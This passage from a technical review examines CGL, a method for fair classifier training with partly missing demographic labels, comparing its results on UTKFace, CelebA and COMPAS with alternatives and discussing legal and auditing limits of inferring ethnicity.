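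CGL did this with less accurate labels. Replacing the uncertain guesses with random draws reduced the share of correct labels from 77.73% to 75.21%, but the worst-class gap was 8.5 points smaller than with pseudo-labels. The kind of labeling error seems to matter more than the number of errors. A group classifier is likely to make the same mistake on similar photographs, such as badly lit ones, and the fair-training method then treats those photographs as typical of the wrong group.

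Jung and colleagues tested this explanation with an "oracle", an artificial group classifier with the same accuracy as the real one but with random errors. MFD was much fairer with the oracle's labels than with pseudo-labels, and CGL's results were close to the oracle's. The supplement describes the oracle in two ways, so its exact construction is unclear. In the text, they replace the real classifier's wrong guesses with random groups, but in the caption, the errors fall on randomly chosen photographs. Both versions remove the pattern from the errors, so both support the explanation.

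CGL's advantage over pseudo-labels was much smaller with the other two fair-training methods. At the 10% ratio, ΔM with FairHSIC was 32.50 for CGL and 33.50 for pseudo-labels, and with LBC it was 34.00 and 36.50. Both differences are within the variation between runs. At the 25% ratio with FairHSIC, pseudo-labels did slightly better than CGL (32.25 versus 33.25).

Jung and colleagues also compared CGL with UPS, a method that guesses missing labels in several rounds and discards the uncertain examples. In tests with LBC on UTKFace, UPS lost accuracy when only a small share of examples had group labels, and CGL mostly did better on both accuracy and fairness.

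Jung and colleagues do not explain in the paper, the supplement or the instructions published with the code how they chose which group labels to remove. If they removed them at random, the labelled photographs were representative of the rest. People who choose to disclose their ethnicity may not be representative of those who don't. The researchers warn in the supplement that CGL would do worse if the labelled and unlabelled data differed, and suggest training the group classifier with techniques designed for such differences.

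The other question is whether the validation set used for tuning had complete group labels. The researchers chose each method's settings by ΔM, which requires group labels. A fully labelled validation set would have given every method more labels than the stated ratio. If they used only the 20% of labelled examples that CGL sets aside, they had about 416 photographs at the 10% ratio. That is about 35 for each combination of class and group, which is very few for measuring a gap between groups.

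### Where CGL did worse

The results were mixed on CelebA's "blond hair" task and on COMPAS. Each cell shows accuracy in per cent, then ΔM in points, at a group-label ratio of 10%.

| Dataset and method | Discard the examples | Pseudo-labels | CGL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, MFD | 88.96 / 5.83 | 90.69 / 10.28 | 90.90 / 7.22 |
| CelebA, FairHSIC | 81.11 / 26.94 | 89.31 / 13.61 | 87.78 / 17.22 |
| CelebA, LBC | 74.86 / 30.00 | 77.57 / 26.11 | 76.39 / 17.50 |
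| COMPAS, MFD | 59.95 / 7.15 | 64.32 / 15.55 | 63.61 / 13.57 |
| COMPAS, FairHSIC | 58.95 / 9.36 | 63.82 / 16.51 | 63.61 / 14.43 |
| COMPAS, LBC | 58.77 / 11.02 | 66.11 / 20.02 | 65.80 / 18.85 |

On CelebA, MFD had a smaller gap when it discarded the examples without group labels, but its accuracy was about two points lower. A tenth of CelebA is nearly as many photographs as the whole of UTKFace, and they are divided among only four combinations of class and group. When only 1% of the examples had group labels, too few remained after discarding the rest, and the gap was 15.56 points, compared with 10.83 with CGL.

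On CelebA, FairHSIC had a smaller gap with pseudo-labels than with CGL at three of the four ratios, and higher accuracy at all four. These figures come from only two runs, and CGL's ΔM at the 10% ratio had a standard deviation of 7.78 points. FairHSIC's gap was 20.56 with every true label but 13.33 with pseudo-labels based on 1% of them. This is hard to explain except by chance or tuning. The same caution applies to CGL's clear lead with LBC.

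On COMPAS, when 10% of the examples had group labels, discarding the rest gave the smallest gap with all three methods. That left about 500 records for training, and accuracy was four to seven points lower than with CGL. Jung and colleagues attribute the smaller gaps to this loss of accuracy, which is plausible at 10% but may not be the whole explanation. With LBC and half the examples labeled, discarding had nearly the same accuracy as CGL (63.90% and 64.20%) and a slightly smaller gap (11.63 and 13.21 points), though the difference is within the variation between runs. With MFD and half the examples labeled, CGL had a much smaller gap than discarding (10.36 and 17.13 points).

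CGL does better against pseudo-labels on COMPAS. Its accuracy was slightly lower in all three cases, but Jung and colleagues plotted the results for every MFD setting and found that CGL offered a better combination of accuracy and fairness. They expect the group classifier to be a weak point on tabular data, where it can overfit severely.

They also warn that CGL can do badly with fair-training methods that are sensitive to wrong group labels, such as adversarial debiasing. On COMPAS with a quarter of the labels, adversarial debiasing with CGL had a gap of 17.96 points, the worst of the four treatments. With a tenth of the labels, the gap was 13.23 points with CGL, compared with 19.57 for pseudo-labels.

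### Adding photographs from FairFace

CGL can also bring in examples from a second dataset that has no group labels. Jung and colleagues added 73,377 photographs from FairFace, a collection of faces with balanced attributes, to the UTKFace training set. They used FairFace's age labels but hid its ethnicity labels from the training methods. A group classifier trained on UTKFace supplied the labels for CGL. The published results on the UTKFace test set are:

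| Training data and method | Accuracy | ΔA | ΔM |
|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace, plain training | 80.29% | 20.17 | 39.0 |
| UTKFace, MFD | 83.46% | 16.67 | 25.0 |
| UTKFace and FairFace, plain training | 81.15% | 15.67 | 24.0 |
| UTKFace and FairFace, MFD with CGL | 84.38% | 13.00 | 19.5 |

Most of the improvement came from the additional photographs. Adding them reduced ΔM by 15 points without any fairness method, and MFD with CGL reduced it by another 4.5. They may have helped because FairFace is balanced as well as large, so a less balanced collection might not have the same effect.

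The table does not show how much CGL itself contributed. That would require also running MFD on the combined data with pseudo-labels or random labels. The setup was also a little easier than a real case, because the researchers used FairFace's ethnicity labels to remove everyone outside the four UTKFace groups. In a truly unlabelled collection, those people would have stayed in and received a wrong label.

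Two rows of the table also appear to be switched. The three figures for plain training on the combined data (81.15%, 15.67 and 24.00) are identical to those in the supplement for MFD on fully labelled UTKFace. If the MFD and plain-training rows were switched, the additional photographs reduced plain training's ΔM to 25.0 instead of 24.0, and MFD with CGL reduced it by a further 5.5 points. Most of the improvement would still come from the data, but Jung and colleagues' observation that plain training on more photographs was fairer than MFD on UTKFace alone would no longer hold.

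## Other answers to missing demographic labels, and the objections

CGL needs some true group labels and fills in the rest, mostly by guessing. Other teams have tried to train fair models with no group labels, with unreliable ones, or with a few true ones used differently. Jung and colleagues argue that existing methods for absent or noisy labels do not solve the problem CGL addresses. Their argument is largely right for absent labels but weaker for noisy ones.

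### Training without any group labels

*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Tatsunori Hashimoto and colleagues, 2018) addresses a feedback loop in which people whom a service treats badly stop using it, so their group shrinks in the next round of training data and the next model serves the remaining members even worse. The paper applies distributionally robust optimization (DRO) to individual examples, whereas FairDRO later applied it to known groups. Training ignores every example whose loss is below a threshold and weights the others by how far they exceed it. With a threshold of 0.5, examples with losses of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 get weights in the ratio 0 : 1 : 4. A badly served group will have many members among the heavily weighted examples, even if nobody has identified the group.

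A weakness of this approach is that mislabelled examples and outliers also have high losses. Preethi Lahoti and colleagues (2020) therefore proposed adversarially reweighted learning (ARL), in which a second model sets the weights from each example's features and target label. The second model learns to maximise the weighted loss while the main model learns to reduce it. Because the weights follow patterns in the data, they tend to rise for many similar examples together rather than for a single outlier.

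Both methods aim to improve accuracy for the worst-served people, not to equalize accuracy across groups. If two groups' accuracies rise from 70% and 90% to 75% and 97%, the worse-off group gains five percentage points, but the gap grows from 20 points to 22.

Kenfack, Kahou and Aïvodji (2023), in *Fairness Under Demographic Scarce Regime*, compared such methods with plain training. On COMPAS, the gap between groups was 32.5 points with plain training, 32.0 with ARL and 29.6 with DRO. On Adult, the gap was 9.1 points with plain training and slightly wider with ARL and DRO. On CelebA, DRO narrowed the gap from 18.3 to 12.9 points. KSMOTE, which clusters the data and treats the clusters as groups, more than doubled the gap on Adult, to 19.6 points. These results support Jung and colleagues' claim, but the comparison is a little unfair to DRO and ARL because both try to raise the accuracy of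 the worst-served group, which Kenfack and colleagues did not report.

*Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) presents a method that forms its own groups of people and gives each group a separate classifier. The aim is for each group to do at least as well with its own classifier as with a shared one, and to have no reason to prefer another group's. On Adult, 90.70% of test examples met both conditions, and accuracy was 83.36%, compared with 81.29% for a single classifier. But these groups need not match sex or ethnicity, so the result is weak evidence about the gap between men and women.

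### Proxies and noisy labels

A lender may know a customer's surname and address but not their ethnicity. In *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2019), Jiahao Chen and colleagues studied how auditors measure disparities when they guess ethnicity from such proxies. Assigning everyone to their most likely group can bias the result, because wrong guesses are often related to the outcome. For example, if the proxy mainly identifies minority customers in poor neighbourhoods, the auditor will attribute the low approval rates there to the whole minority. Nathan Kallus, Xiaojie Mao and Angela Zhou considered cases where one dataset links the proxies to outcomes and another links them to ethnicity. Many disparities can fit the same two datasets, so they calculated the range of possible values instead of a single estimate.

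Neither of these methods trains a classifier, so they do not solve CGL's problem. *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups* (2020), by Serena Wang and colleagues, comes closer. It starts from group labels that are partly wrong and requires the classifier to be fair for every possible set of true groups within a given distance of the recorded ones. If the estimate of the noise is right, the requirement also covers the real groups. The classifier loses some accuracy because it has to satisfy the requirement for many groupings that do not exist.

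Jung and colleagues correctly say that methods for noisy labels cannot be applied directly when labels are missing. But pseudo-labelling turns missing labels into noisy ones, and the validation examples that CGL sets aside could be used to estimate the noise. Jung and colleagues did not test this combination, so it remains possible that robust training on pseudo-labels would match CGL.

*FairSplit* (2026) introduces a fair-training method and tests it on CelebA with some group labels removed or flipped, to compare the damage from missing and wrong labels. It measures the demographic-parity gap, the difference between groups in how often the model makes a positive prediction.

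| Group labels | Gap in positive predictions |
|---|---|
| Plain training | 52.8 points |
| 10% missing | 21.8 points |
| 30% missing | 28.0 points |
| 50% missing | 36.7 points |
| 70% missing | 46.5 points |
| 10% wrong | 28.3 points |

In this test, the benefit disappeared when 30% of the labels were wrong, but some of it remained when as many as 70% were missing. Wrong labels therefore did about as much damage as three times as many missing ones, which raises a question about CGL's random labels. With two equally large groups, a random label is wrong half the time, so giving random labels to 60% of the examples makes 30% of all the labels wrong. *FairSplit* applies only the accuracy loss to examples with missing labels. CGL's random labels work with any fair-training method, but where a method can skip the fairness term for an uncertain example, skipping it may be better.

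### Other uses of a few true labels

*Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels*, by Lokhande and colleagues (2022), defines a set of group assignments that very probably contains the true one, instead of relying on one guess per person. It then trains the model against the worst assignment in that set. The paper reports better performance for minority groups with no loss of overall accuracy. Like DRO, the method is designed to help the worst-off group and does not require equal accuracy across groups.

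*Fair Contrastive Learning for Facial Attribute Classification* presents FSCL+, which changes how the network learns features. Contrastive learning makes features similar for photographs in the same class and different for photographs in different classes. If most of the people in one class are women, the network can use signs of sex to separate the classes. FSCL+ therefore contrasts each photograph only with photographs of the same sex in other classes, so that sex no longer helps to separate them. It also gives equal weight to each combination of class and group, whatever its size.

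When some group labels were missing, the researchers tried two approaches. One used pseudo-labels for the rest, and the other applied the fair loss only to the labelled photographs. These are the better results for each ratio on CelebA's "attractive" label:

| Share with group labels | Accuracy | Average gap between men and women |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary contrastive learning) | 80.5% | 30.5 points |
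| 5% | 78.5% | 18.8 points |
| 10% | 79.6% | 16.5 points |
| 25% | 79.5% | 13.4 points |
| 50% | 79.4% | 12.8 points |
| 100% | 79.1% | 6.5 points |

Using only 5% of the labels reduced the gap by more than a third, but when half of the labels were missing, the gap was still nearly twice its lowest value. The pseudo-labels here included every guess, however uncertain, so applying CGL's confidence threshold might improve them.

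Zhang, Kuang and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness-Aware Contrastive Learning with Partially Annotated Sensitive Attributes*, object to training the main model on guessed labels, because wrong guesses could make it less fair. They use the known labels, 5% of the total in their main setting, to train an image editor that produces a male and a female version of each face. The main model then learns to give both versions similar features. The editor and a group classifier also train each other on confident guesses, but the main model never receives them. The method resembles CKD, except that CKD needs every person's recorded sex. Like CKD, it may not stop the model from relying on hair length.

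Missing group labels are also a problem in dataset distillation, which compresses a training set into a few artificial examples. *Fair Dataset Distillation via Cross-Group Barycenter Alignment* (2026) fills in the missing labels by clustering. With only 5% of the labels, its method was still less biased than ordinary dataset distillation, but it fell further short of its own results with all the true labels on the more complex image datasets.

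### CGL in an outside test

Outside tests of CGL seem to be rare, and none seems to date from 2025 or 2026. The most useful is the comparison by Kenfack and colleagues. They trained the group classifier on 20% of each dataset, then trained the final model, a logistic regression, on 70% of the remainder without true group labels. They tested it on the other 30%, which kept its true group labels, and averaged the results over seven runs.

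Their own method, FairDSR, also looks for uncertain guesses. It runs the group classifier several times with different parts of the network switched off and averages the probabilities for each group. If $q_a$ is the average for group $a$, the uncertainty about a person is the entropy of these averages:

$$H = \sum_a q_a \log \frac{1}{q_a}$$

The uncertainty score is zero when the classifier is sure of the group and largest when both groups are equally likely. On Adult, the best cutoff was 0.30, so FairDSR kept only people whose most likely group had a probability of at least about 91%. It discarded the others, whereas CGL would have kept them with random group labels.

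The table gives accuracy in per cent, then the equalized-odds gap in points. FairDA, another method for partly labelled data, transfers what it learns from the labelled examples to the unlabelled ones.

| Method | Adult | COMPAS | CelebA ("attractive") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 85.1 / 9.1 | 68.1 / 32.5 | 80.3 / 18.3 |
| FairDA | 80.9 / 7.8 | 66.8 / 26.5 | 80.2 / 16.5 |
| Pseudo-labels | 82.9 / 1.9 | 63.4 / 8.0 | 80.0 / 3.6 |
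| CGL | 83.4 / 2.6 | 61.2 / 6.5 | 78.2 / 2.0 |
| FairDSR | 83.0 / 1.8 | 67.6 / 7.4 | 79.3 / 0.7 |
| All true group labels | 82.9 / 1.7 | 63.4 / 4.1 | 78.2 / 1.7 |

CGL narrowed the gap far more than FairDA did and came close to the results with all the true labels. Its advantage over pseudo-labels is much less clear. CGL's gap was slightly wider than with pseudo-labels on Adult. On COMPAS and CelebA it was slightly narrower, but accuracy was about two points lower. FairDSR was more than six points more accurate than CGL on COMPAS, with a similar gap, and did better on both measures on CelebA.

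Small differences in this table mean little. The paper defines its equalized-odds measure as the sum of the gaps in the two classes, but some published values are smaller than the gap in one class alone, which is impossible for a sum. The paper also describes CGL's random draw as depending on a person's features as well as their class, unlike in the original method, although the researchers say they used the published code.

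The test also left out the conditions in which CGL had done best, which were four groups and MFD as the fair-training method. Every dataset had only two groups, and the CelebA model received a list of facial attributes instead of photographs.

### Inferring what people did not disclose

Jung and colleagues cite the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, as one reason why group labels are missing. When a label is missing, CGL guesses the person's ethnicity or sex, even though that person may have refused to give it.

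European law complicates guessing the missing labels. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, with exceptions such as explicit consent. Sex is not a listed characteristic. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice held in case C-184/20 that Article 9 also covers information from which others can deduce a listed characteristic. For example, publishing the name of someone's partner can reveal their sexual orientation. In a 2023 case involving Meta, C-252/21, the court added that the prohibition applies whether or not the information is correct. On this reasoning, an ethnicity that CGL guesses from a photograph is probably sensitive data even when the guess is wrong.

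The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, makes a narrow exception in Article 10(5), which lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough, and delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending this permission to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them. The Act also bans systems that infer a person's race from biometric data, but it exempts the labelling of lawfully acquired biometric datasets, an exemption that may cover CGL's use on training photographs. Under the 2024 text, a company would still have to explain why it needed to guess everyone's ethnicity instead of training on volunteers' labels.

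Supporters of CGL could reply that it needs the guesses only during training, not in the finished classifier. Deleting the guesses afterwards limits the harm, but the company has still processed the data. Supporters could also argue that a model trained without a fairness method may pick up ethnicity from a face anyway and use it to people's disadvantage. This seems the better reply, but it justifies only the purpose of the inference, and people still have not consented to it.

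Kenfack and colleagues acknowledge the ethical problem and suggest a version of FairDSR with no fairness term. It trains only on people whose group the classifier cannot determine, on the theory that a model can hardly discriminate by a characteristic that cannot be inferred. But the group classifier must still be run on everyone to find these people. The benefit is also doubtful. On COMPAS, the gap fell only from 32.5 to 30.0 points. A similar experiment on Adult reduced the demographic-parity gap from 8 points to less than 1, but accuracy fell from 82% to about 77%. Since roughly 76% of people in Adult have incomes below the threshold, a model that predicted a low income for everybody would be almost as accurate and have no gap.

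### Measuring the gap without trustworthy labels

CGL reduces the number of group labels needed for training, but someone still has to check whether the classifier is fair, and guessed labels are a poor substitute for true ones in that check. Suppose two equally large groups differ in accuracy by 20 points and a group classifier mislabels 20% of each at random. Each guessed group is then 80% one true group and 20% the other, so the measured gap is only 12 points. If the group classifier's errors are related to the mistakes of the classifier being checked, the measured gap can also be too large. A more accurate group classifier does not necessarily give a more accurate estimate of bias. Kenfack and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Pranjal Awasthi and colleagues in which the most accurate group classifier did not give the best estimate.

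One answer is to collect true labels, with consent, for a test set only. Kenfack and colleagues assume that such labels exist, but admit that this may be unrealistic. Measuring accuracy gaps precisely also takes many labels. If accuracy is about 80% and the test set has 100 people from each of two groups in a class, the 95% margin of error for the accuracy gap between the groups is about 11 percentage points. With 1,000 from each group, it is about 3.5 points. UTKFace has twelve combinations of class and group, so that margin would require 12,000 labelled test photographs, almost six times the number of group labels CGL used for training at the 10% ratio.

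The worst-class gap is especially sensitive to chance because it is a maximum. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, illustrates this kind of problem with US census data divided by race and sex. Rerunning plain training with a different random seed, which also changed the records the model trained on, typically made the hardest-hit subgroup lose 5.6 points more accuracy than the population as a whole. An organisation that compared two classifiers only once could easily mistake such a difference for an effect of fair training.

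### When people who withhold labels are different

CGL's guesses are reliable only if the people with known labels resemble those without. Researchers who label only some photographs to save money can ensure this by choosing the photographs at random. But researchers cannot ensure it when people decide for themselves whether to disclose their ethnicity, so CGL's assumptions are least secure where privacy is the reason for using it.

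CGL's confident guesses are more dangerous in this situation than its random labels. The algorithm chooses its confidence threshold using people who disclosed their group, so it may accept many wrong guesses about people who did not. The random labels add no false pattern, but they leave any gap among those people unmeasured.

Jung and colleagues suggest group DRO as one remedy, which would protect the groups that the group classifier does worst on. This could help if the unlabelled data contain more people from a group the classifier does poorly on. It would help less if the people who withhold their labels differ from the labelled members of their group.

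Tomar tested whether missing demographic labels would change which of five training methods an auditor chose. Some tests removed labels at random. Tomar also tested a simple form of non-random missingness, in which every race-and-sex group except the largest kept its labels only a quarter as often as the largest did. Across all the tests, missing labels changed the choice in 37.3% of comparisons, while rerunning the audit with complete labels and a different seed changed it in 53.8%. This is only mildly reassuring for CGL, because none of the five methods guessed missing labels, the non-random missingness depended only on people's group, and the auditor always had the true labels for evaluation.

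A more ambitious answer is to model why labels are missing. *Decision-Target Reversal under Informative Label Missingness* (2026) studies this for target labels. If the hardest examples to classify are the most likely to lack a label, a missing label suggests that an example is hard, and a partly labelled dataset can sometimes produce a better classifier than a fully labelled one. This advantage can reverse when different errors are weighted differently. Applying the idea to group labels would require a credible model of who withholds their ethnicity and why, which is hard to check because those people have chosen not to disclose it.
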